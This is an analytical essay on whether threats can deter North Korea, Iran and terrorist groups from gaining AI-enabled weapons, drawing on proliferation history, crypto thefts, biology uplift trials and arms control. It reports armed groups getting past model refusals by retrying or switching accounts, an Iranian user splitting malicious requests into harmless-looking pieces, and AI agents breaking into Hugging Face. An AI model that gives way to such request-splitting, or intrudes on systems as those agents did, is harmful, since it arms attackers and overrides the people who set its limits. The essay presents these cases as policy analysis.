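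Defenders of North Korea's choice cite Libya most often. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011 an uprising began against him, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

Gaddafi had no bomb to give up, however, and much of his uranium enrichment equipment was still in its packaging. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Libya failed to build a bomb because its state was too weak to run the programme, and eight more years might not have fixed that. A working bomb might have kept NATO away, but it would have been little use against rebels in Libya's own cities. Libya's case still shows that foreign governments can't reliably promise a disarmed ruler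 that they will stay out of a later crisis, because they don't know what they will want to do when it comes.

Iran's intentions are less clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, says Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies it has ever sought a bomb. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Enriched further, that would be enough for as many as ten bombs. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, then went to war with it in February 2026.

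Kim concludes that Iran stopped too soon. But Trump gave the nuclear programme as a reason for the attack, so one could equally conclude that Iran went too far. Its programme was advanced enough to provoke a preventive war but not to deter one. We can't tell whether Iran would have been safer with no enrichment at all, or whether rushing to build a bomb would have led to an earlier attack.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left outsiders not knowing where the uranium is. In November 2026, inspectors still could not verify the stockpile's location or condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran told the IAEA it would not discuss resuming inspections while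 the US president was publicly threatening more attacks. This may be an excuse, but it also illustrates Schelling's point from the threatened state's side, since a government that expects to be bombed anyway has little reason to show inspectors what is left.

People usually choose these three cases because they fit Kim's lesson. South Africa was also isolated and under sanctions when it dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and nobody invaded it. Kazakhstan handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory and has had no war with a foreign power since.

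### Why preventive force fits AI badly

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied many more cases in *Nuclear Politics* (2017). They argue that states want the bomb when their security is seriously threatened, but that a weak state seldom gets one without a powerful protector, because a stronger enemy can attack before the bomb is finished. On this view, North Korea succeeded because war against it would have been very destructive, while Libya and Iran were more exposed to attack. This explanation fits the record better than a general rule that weak states arm because they are weak.

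Attacking can also make the problem worse. Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a larger, secret weapons programme. States also seek nuclear weapons for reasons other than fear of enemies. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found in *Making It Personal* (2014) that dictators who rule with few checks on their power are more likely than other leaders to pursue them. Such a ruler may want the weapon for prestige or to impress his own generals, in which case a promise not to attack won't change his mind.

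Most of this research concerns the years between starting a nuclear programme and having a bomb, when an enemy can detect the programme and attack it. A government that downloads an AI model does not go through such a period. An enemy could attack a drone factory, but it looks much like other factories and makes a weapon that dozens of states already own. A great power is unlikely to start a war because a weak state has put better software in its drones. Threats can therefore do little to stop rogue states from acquiring most kinds of AI, though they can still affect how those states use it.

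They seem to have done so with drones. Iran had a large stock of Shaheds for years but fired thousands of them at the Gulf states only after the United States and Israel had attacked it. This suggests that fear of retaliation had been holding Iran back, and that such fear disappears quickly once the retaliation has begun, since a regime already fighting to survive has less to lose.

### North Korea's drones and thefts

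Information about North Korea's AI weapons comes mainly from state media, which reported that Kim Jong Un watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025. In October 2026 they reported that he wanted "absolute superiority" in drones and wanted AI in unmanned weapons to be a top priority, according to *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* (2026). TRT World's undated *Kim oversees North Korea attack drone test, pushes AI advancement* says he also ordered more mass production.

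None of this confirms that the AI works. Official photographs from October appear to show a drone hitting a vehicle, but they can't show whether software or a pilot steered it. Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* (2026) notes that some of the small drones seemed to use fibre-optic cable, as drones in Ukraine do. The cable keeps the pilot connected despite jamming, so those drones need less AI. The article also describes advanced stealth and AI drones as unlikely because North Korea would have to smuggle in the chips or get them from Russia or China, but it names no source for this.

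The evidence for North Korea's cyber theft is much better. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two days later the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking operation it calls TraderTraitor. Two private companies that trace cryptocurrency had already reached the same conclusion. But Trump said publicly, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). North Korea denies that it hacks for money, and in March its foreign ministry called such charges "absurd slander", according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

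The sum was nearly a fifth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. Exchanges and other companies froze about $2.8 billion of it, leaving the thieves with around 11% of a year's output before laundering costs. UN experts estimated in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be funding about 40% of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programmes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts thefts since 2017, and 58% of its total comes from 2026. Money on this scale makes every other weapon easier to afford. Adam Farrar, a former White House official quoted by The Straits Times, thinks North Korea now has enough for warships and drones as well as missiles.

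How much AI contributed is uncertain. An investigator at TRM Labs infers from TraderTraitor's new techniques that the group uses AI heavily, but has not shown that it does. The growth in the thefts fits that explanation. The FBI blamed the group for stealing $308 million from a Japanese exchange (FBI, 2024) and for the previous record, the $1.5 billion Bybit theft (FBI, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). But the group was already breaking records with the weaker AI of early 2025, and it may have just picked a bigger target. Binance's first findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop.

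There is firmer evidence for a more modest use of AI, employment fraud. Fortune (2025) reports that North Koreans have taken jobs at cryptocurrency companies and used AI to pretend they were working from other countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud with help from Claude, the company's own model.

Deterrence has not prevented North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts. The FBI responded to the largest one by publishing 628 cryptocurrency addresses and urging companies to block them. North Korea already faces heavy sanctions, and no country is going to bomb a nuclear-armed state over stolen cryptocurrency. Its hackers can therefore expect little extra punishment for crimes that kill nobody.

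### Iran's AI at home and abroad

In October 2026 Iran's supreme leader called for more AI in the country's security, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). The state television channel Press TV had already claimed in *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) that Iran was adopting AI-guided missiles and coordinated drone swarms. These claims are unverified, and Iran has an incentive to exaggerate. Iran also says that its Fattah-2 missile is a hypersonic glider, but Sherman reports that experts suspect it is an older ballistic missile with a manoeuvrable warhead.

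The best evidence comes from American AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user linked to Iran who had Claude help compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The material, which included names from captions on military photographs and the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, was all public, so Claude mainly saved the user time. Another Iranian user built malware through free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

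Google says Iranian hackers use its AI tools much more than the more sophisticated hackers of Russia, China and North Korea do, according to tportal's *Iranci ne sjede prekriženih ruku, već mijenjaju taktiku*, which draws on a *Financial Times* article. We would expect this if AI helps weaker hackers most, though better hackers may also be better at hiding their use of it. In the same report, OpenAI says that its models, with their safeguards, give such users no new hacking abilities. Some of Iran's most worrying cyber operations may not involve AI. In April 2026 the FBI and other US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting industrial controllers in American critical infrastructure.

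Much of the Iranian activity that Anthropic found was aimed at Iranians. One user designed parts of a surveillance system that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. A separate group analysed social media posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Such surveillance may be worth more to the government than a better drone. Gaddafi's fall began with an uprising, and cheap surveillance protects a ruler against uprisings in a way that nuclear weapons can't. Foreign threats are also unlikely to deter this surveillance, because governments rarely use force over how another state watches its own people.

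Anthropic could ban these users, but The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* points out that nobody can monitor or ban users of open-weight models in this way. The known cases are therefore only part of what Iran does with AI, and will probably become a smaller part as open models improve.

### Letting others race

Rogue states rarely need to lead a race because they can buy, copy or steal what the leaders make. Nuclear weapons technology spread this way too. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for enriching uranium from the Netherlands, where he had worked, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Buying a technology is easier than using it, and Libya left some of its equipment in unopened boxes. But running a downloaded AI model takes far less skill than running an enrichment plant.

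A race between great powers helps rogue states in a second way, because powers that need help will offer something in return. North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, by South Korea's count, along with shells and rockets. Analysts cited by WTOP News say it has received food, fuel, battlefield data that help it improve its weapons, and possibly sensitive military technology. In 2024, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A leading power could not prevent this spread even if it kept all its own secrets, because its rival can supply the weaker state.

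Weak states usually follow stronger ones in military technology, but Iran is an exception. Shafaq News' *AI reshapes Iran-Israel-US conflict as cyber warfare expands* describes it as avoiding competition in expensive AI and combining cyber operations with cheap drones. Although under sanctions, Iran designed the Shahed drone, which was good enough for two much stronger powers to adopt. Russia built it in bulk, and the United States copied it from captured examples. Tegmark describes the opposite path, with the technology spreading from a superpower's factories to everyone else.

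### Objections to the label

The term "rogue state" reflects American policy as much as the states themselves. The State Department dropped it in 2000 in favour of "states of concern", the next administration revived it, and Libya lost the label after 2003 under the same ruler. Rubio, in contrasting Kim with Iran, also treats two states in the category as quite different kinds of government. The Indian scholar Amitabh Mattoo, quoted in International Business Times Singapore's *North Korea's Nuclear Defiance Highlights NPT's "Apartheid" Problem*, goes further, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty institutionalised nuclear "inequality and apartheid". The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and includes a promise of eventual disarmament, which has not happened.

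The label "rogue state" is not a good basis for inferring a government's motives. The argument depends on weakness, fear of attack and existing isolation, which don't always go together. North Korea is poor and heavily sanctioned, but it has nuclear weapons and two powerful friends. Iran has far more trade to lose and much less protection, so a threat that might restrain one could have no effect on the other.

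Such governments are also more cautious than the word "rogue" implies. North Korea has not started a war since the Korean War ended in 1953, although it shelled a South Korean island in 2010 and has sent troops to help Russia fight Ukraine. Iran stayed short of a bomb for more than two decades. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons help states defend themselves but rarely help them extract concessions. This caution suggests that threats still deter open attacks. It is weaker evidence that they deter theft, sabotage and help to armed groups, which both governments have used because such acts are hard to trace or not worth a war to the victim.

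Large powers can be more reckless than small ones, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A poor state is also unlikely to train the first AI system that escapes human control, because it can't afford the computing power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company.

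## Why terrorists are harder to deter and what limits them

Threats can restrain North Korea and Iran, but most terrorist groups have little that an enemy can find, and some of their members want to die. The earlier test therefore set the terrorist group's expected punishment, qL, at zero, so that only the difficulty of building the weapon, K, held the group back. That was a simplification, because some groups have a good deal to lose, and K includes the need for skill and secrecy as well as money.

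### Where threats of punishment fail

A government trying to punish a group that has no territory has to strike among people who may have nothing to do with the group, and this can help the group. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists often want to provoke governments into self-defeating responses. If a raid kills ten fighters but angers fifty other people into joining, the group ends up larger than before.

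A government also has to know whom to punish. Biberman, in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, argues that threats would be nearly useless against genetically engineered diseases, because the victims might not notice an attack at first and might never trace it. In 2001, five people died after somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, says that methods have improved since then but that investigators are still not fully ready to identify the next attacker.

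Bombings and shootings are much easier to trace. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that investigators had identified the culprits in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of its major allies. Many groups also claim their attacks because they want publicity. The anonymous drone that worries Tegmark would therefore be more useful to an assassin or a government than to a group that wants credit.

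Threatening to kill a suicide bomber won't deter him, but the commanders who send him usually want to live, and their organisation wants something a government may be able to withhold. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva made this argument in *Deterring Terrorism: It Can Be Done* (2006). One of their cases was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the Philippines that stood to lose a possible peace settlement if it kept helping foreign jihadists. Their argument doesn't extend to a person who acts alone and has no cause anyone could bargain over.

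### Making attacks harder

Governments can also rely on denial, making an attack harder to carry out or less likely to succeed. In the test, denial raises K or lowers G, the gain from having the weapon, while punishment raises qL. Denial works best against the actors that are hardest to punish. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly can't block a state programme, which other governments have to deter. A lone attacker has to buy nearly everything from somebody who might refuse, whereas a state can build its own laboratories and train its own scientists.

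Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures that RAND proposed in August 2026 against AI-enabled biological attacks, including limits on dangerous information and materials, better detection of misuse, and deterrence. Several leading AI companies already vet users before giving them access to advanced biological capabilities. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also check their customers and orders, but Harvard's Belfer Center found that US rules covered federally funded research and did not bind every private supplier. The US government has since imposed new rules on such orders, and biosecurity experts have given them restrained praise.

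Defenders can also make a successful attack less damaging. When the Provisional IRA used homemade bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. Vaccines and early detection of outbreaks similarly limit the harm from disease. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on medicines and vaccines and on preventing misuse, has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

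Infiltration is effective partly because secret groups have to deal with outsiders. In 2018 German police arrested an Islamic State sympathiser in Cologne who had already produced a toxin, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases. In 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms, was using pagers because it feared Israel could track its members' phones. Israeli intelligence had sold it the pagers through front companies, with explosives hidden inside. The explosions killed about a dozen people, two of them children, and wounded thousands. A group that experiments with a new weapon exposes itself further because it has to find suppliers, recruit specialists and run tests. CSIS lists this exposure among the reasons terrorist groups innovate so little.

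Screening a whole population for attackers burdens many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a country's 50 million adults are able and willing to carry out a serious attack. A screening system that caught 99 of them but wrongly flagged one innocent adult in a thousand would produce about 50,000 innocent suspects, roughly 500 for every attacker caught. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin warns that surveillance may be necessary against people with dangerous AI and still spread to other uses until it supports a dictatorship. Screening orders for a few dangerous materials affects far fewer people than watching everybody.

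### Why price matters most here

A fall in price that changes little for a rogue state can decide whether a terrorist group has the weapon at all. The number of potential attackers can therefore grow quickly even if nobody becomes more violent:

Expected attackers = groups or individuals with intent × share able to afford and carry out the attack

If 10,000 groups and individuals around the world want to carry out a certain kind of attack and one in 1,000 is able to, there are 10 expected attackers. If the weapon becomes cheaper and easier to use, so that one in 100 is able to, there are 100. These numbers are invented, but however many want to attack, a tenfold rise in the share who are able to means a tenfold rise in expected attackers.

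A threat that works 90% of the time can keep a government fairly safe from one enemy state, but it is almost worthless against 100 attackers, because only one of them has to ignore it. The table shows the chance of at least one attack if each capable attacker decides independently.

| Chance that each attacker holds back | 1 attacker | 10 attackers | 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
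| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If the share of people able to carry out an attack rises tenfold, threats must fail about a tenth as often to keep the danger the same. No government can expect that, because a threat has to reach each person separately and matter to him. By contrast, one denial measure can block many attackers at once. If every supplier refuses to sell a dangerous material to unknown customers, it hardly matters whether 10 or 100 people try to order it. But a gap in the screening could also let all of them through.

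Intent varies greatly between weapons, although the example fixes it at 10,000. Many groups would like a drone that can drop a grenade on a checkpoint, but very few would want to start a pandemic. The harm from each attack varies even more, so a handful of able attackers with a pathogen could be more dangerous than thousands with drones.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the preference for bombs

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, including trained scientists and engineers, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, and biosecurity experts still use the case to illustrate what AI might make easier, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*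 (2026).

For a group with such resources, this was largely a failure. In 2004 jihadists killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid with ordinary explosives, which cost far less than Aum's laboratories and purpose-built chemical plant. Strict policing can't explain the failure, because the Japanese authorities left the cult mostly undisturbed for years.

Aum's experience suggests that AI could help terrorists without removing all the obstacles they face. Several of Aum's mistakes came from not understanding its own materials, and a good technical adviser might have caught them. But money and scientific degrees weren't enough, because an attack also depends on practical skill, equipment and competent organisation. Better advice would probably have taken Aum further, but it would not have fixed a secretive organisation run by a guru whose followers were afraid to bring him bad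 news.

Few groups have tried to follow Aum's example. CSIS reports that guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. These weapons are cheap, familiar and frightening enough. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Most groups also claim to fight on behalf of other people. Even Islamic State would not want to infect large numbers of its own supporters, and a contagious disease could infect them as well as the group's enemies.

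The same reasoning does not apply to cults that expect the end of the world, or to people who simply hate society. The FBI now calls the latter "nihilistic violent extremists", and they often act alone or in loose online networks. Such people have no supporters to protect, but they usually also lack Aum's money and scientists. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that terrorists, lone attackers and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, because the weapons are so complex to make and use. Few groups or individuals have had both the intent and the ability to cause mass death, but easily available expert advice could increase that number.

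### How armed groups use AI and drones

The most detailed evidence on terrorists' use of AI comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both main factions had set up specialist units that questioned commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and passed the answers to commanders, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops and trained selected leaders. One reported course had 30 to 50 participants.

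The groups used AI to plan and review attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives. One former fighter said they had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and later learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. When a model refused a request, trained users often found a way around the refusal or switched to another account. Juelich did not test whether these workarounds would still work against the latest safeguards.

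The interviews are good evidence that organised groups use AI, but weak evidence of how much it helps them. Juelich did not measure the benefit or claim that AI had enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. An experienced commander might have worked out without AI that 200 men were too many. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. That judgement may be right about the tools but understate how well some groups have organised their use. Some former members said they were open to weapons that would kill many people, although the groups' use of AI has so far been conventional.

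Smaller actors use AI in similar ways. Indian investigators say that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, who was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had learned about building an explosive device from YouTube and ChatGPT. DW reports that extremists on the messaging app Telegram exchange prompts and share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. These extremists won't train a frontier model, but they don't need to, since open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones.

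Drones have spread to armed groups with little help from AI. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Boko Haram's Islamic State faction later attacked a military base in Nigeria's Borno state with four drones carrying grenades, which Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes as the faction's first direct drone attack. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that former members told Juelich they had asked AI how to improve explosives carried by drones. The Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba has used a drone to drop one of its members into the Indian state of Punjab.

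These accounts support Tegmark's prediction that cheap drones would reach terrorists, though most of the drones were adapted civilian products and did not come from a superpower's weapons factories. None of the accounts describes a weapon that chose its own target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped these drones.

### What the novice trial found

Worries about AI and mass-casualty weapons mostly concern uplift, the added ability to do harm that a person or group gains from using AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks in the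 summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The AI companies' extra filters against dangerous requests were switched off.

Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a statistically insignificant difference. Those with AI got further on average in most of the tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the results estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to complete a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered their chances, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

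So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed, so they overestimated both the novices and the AI. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, avoid discovery and make all the steps work together.

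Their best estimate for the three core tasks together was a 1.32-fold increase, with an upper limit of about 2.35. If the ability to carry out an attack depended entirely on such tasks, the 10 expected attackers in the earlier example would become 13, or at most about 24. Both are far below 100, but these figures apply to novices using mid-2025 models.

Newer models might do better, because the old ones often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That 41% success rate is high for novices if the hands-on work was the main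 obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and done equally well in the laboratory, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes.

The reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people get only from practice, will keep novices from doing harm. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. AI already helps novices a great deal with purely computer-based work. When Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the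 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Results on computer-based tasks have so far overstated what novices can do in a laboratory, and it is unclear how much of that gap remains with current models.

### Better models and better-equipped attackers

In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own model, so it deserves less weight than an independent trial, but it is consistent with the trial's findings. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts can discard bad advice and use the rest. If so, AI will help states and groups with trained scientists, such as Aum, before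 it helps a person working alone.

Some requests to Anthropic fit this pattern. A Greek report by Enikos on a *New York Times* analysis says that questions about pathogens apparently came from foreign state laboratories. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several users who might have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. In the same report, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy says today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but thinks specialised biology models could change this. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety is more worried, and told *The Irish Times* that a serious bioweapon incident could come within a year.

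Nobody has published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Participants in the 2025 trial worked alone and had almost no experience, so it also didn't test the groups that matter most. A small team with one trained biologist, a current model and several months might do much better, or it might fail to obtain materials, a step the trial did not test. Researchers can't safely run the full experiment, so any estimate of the share of groups that are capable will depend partly on judgement.

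### Groups armed by states

Hezbollah and the Houthis don't fit neatly into either category. The Houthis govern most of Yemen's population from the capital, Sanaa. Hezbollah has seats in Lebanon's parliament, runs hospitals and schools, and has long dominated the south of the country. The United States lists both as terrorist organisations, but they have far more for an enemy to threaten than a small secret cell does.

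Punishment has influenced both Hezbollah and the Houthis. In 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers, and Israel responded with a month of war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterward that he would not have ordered the operation had he known it would lead to such a war. The border then stayed fairly quiet for 17 years, partly because Hezbollah's growing stock of rockets also deterred Israel. That restraint ended in October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing in support of Hamas. American bombing had a narrower effect on the Houthis. Under the truce of May 2025 they agreed to leave American ships alone, but that July they sank two merchant ships that were not American.

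A state sponsor can remove the price barrier. The Houthis could not have developed anti-ship ballistic missiles alone, but with Iranian help they became the first force to use them in combat. In the test, Iran pays most of K and the group keeps the weapon. Patrols can raise the price again by intercepting shipments. In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis said they had seized about 750 tons of Iranian weapons bound for the group. Even so, enough weapons had already reached the group to keep most traffic away from the Suez Canal.

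Sponsors are easier to find than the groups they arm, but they may still go unpunished. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's most important oil-processing plant. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and UN investigators doubted that the weapons had come from Yemen. Both countries were confident enough that Iran was responsible, but neither struck back militarily, because they feared a wider war.

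Fear of a wider war also restrains sponsors. CSIS expects them to offer deniable help with propaganda, cyberattacks and selected operations rather than supply weapons for indiscriminate mass killing, because a group might use advanced AI in ways its sponsor didn't expect or want. Lieber and Press argued that a state would not give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon, because the state would risk retaliation and lose control over the target. This caution has worked reasonably well to keep missiles and warheads from armed groups, which can get them only from a state. It does less to keep AI from them. Boko Haram, for example, learned from other jihadists how to use commercial models, without any government's help.

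A state sponsor can also stop being cautious once war has begun, as Iran did with its own drones. American authorities have arrested a senior member of Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia close to Tehran, and accuse him of planning attacks on Jewish sites in the United States.

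## Whether leading powers act together to keep dangerous AI from others

A government that worries about armed groups using its weapons has reason to want its rivals to be careful too. If all the leading powers lose when dangerous technology reaches weaker actors, they should sometimes work together to prevent that, even while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons. On AI, the United States and China have so far agreed mainly to keep talking, while the United States and Russia have resisted binding limits on autonomous weapons.

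### A bargain between nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five of its members keep nuclear weapons, even though they were enemies. They submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967, during the Vietnam War. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the treaty as collusion between the superpowers to keep everyone else, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. For example, the United States gave up a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany a share in controlling the weapons.

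The superpowers kept cooperating after 1968. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union then joined other exporters to set common rules for nuclear sales. In August 1977 the Soviet Union found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert and told the United States, which confirmed the discovery. Pressure from several governments stopped the test.

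None of this required either superpower to disarm. A power can sincerely oppose the spread of a weapon while building more of its own. The superpowers' combined stockpile grew from nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s.

The United States and the Soviet Union were slow to cooperate on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. In 1946 the US Congress banned the sharing of nuclear weapons information even with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. While the United States was the only nuclear power, the Soviet Union was the country it most wanted to keep from getting the bomb. The two countries submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty 18 years after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union also helped China's nuclear programme until 1959 and became more interested in nonproliferation after it fell out with China.

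The superpowers colluded successfully against weak states and dependent allies, but they never managed to act together against a challenger like China. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how Americans would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and Washington did not want to be involved.

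### Why rivals seldom limit each other

Arms control agreements are rare, even though limiting both sides' weapons should save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman blame the difficulty of inspection. Inspectors must see enough to know that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they endanger its security. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries.

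Inspections can endanger the country being inspected, as in Iraq. UN inspectors needed access to military and security sites to check that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The same access could help an enemy find targets, and American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, including some sites that inspectors had visited.

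An example with invented numbers shows why there may be no level of inspection that both deters cheating and is acceptable to the countries being inspected. Suppose a country gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Cheating then brings no expected gain once inspectors have at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to each country, but each loses 12 times the chance of detection through the secrets inspectors learn, because more thorough inspections reveal more. A country will accept the agreement only if the chance of detection is below about 42%, so inspections with a chance between 33% and 42% would work. If the loss from revealed secrets is instead 20 times the chance of detection, the upper limit falls to 25%, which is too low to deter cheating.

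The superpowers partly avoided this problem in 1972, when they limited their long-range missiles. Each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite without learning much that the other needed to hide. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what runs inside it, and an inspector who could find out might also learn how the best models work.

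The United States and China would fear inspections for different reasons. The leader has more methods worth copying, so it would worry that inspectors would help the challenger catch up. The challenger would worry more that inspectors would tell the leader which facilities to sabotage or deprive of chips.

Better technology might let inspectors check compliance while learning less. Yonadav Shavit proposed one scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each advanced chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the chip's owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that the owner's records could reproduce them. If a country used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least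 one chip used for that run. The scheme depends on finding all the chips, because the sample would not include those in a secret data centre.

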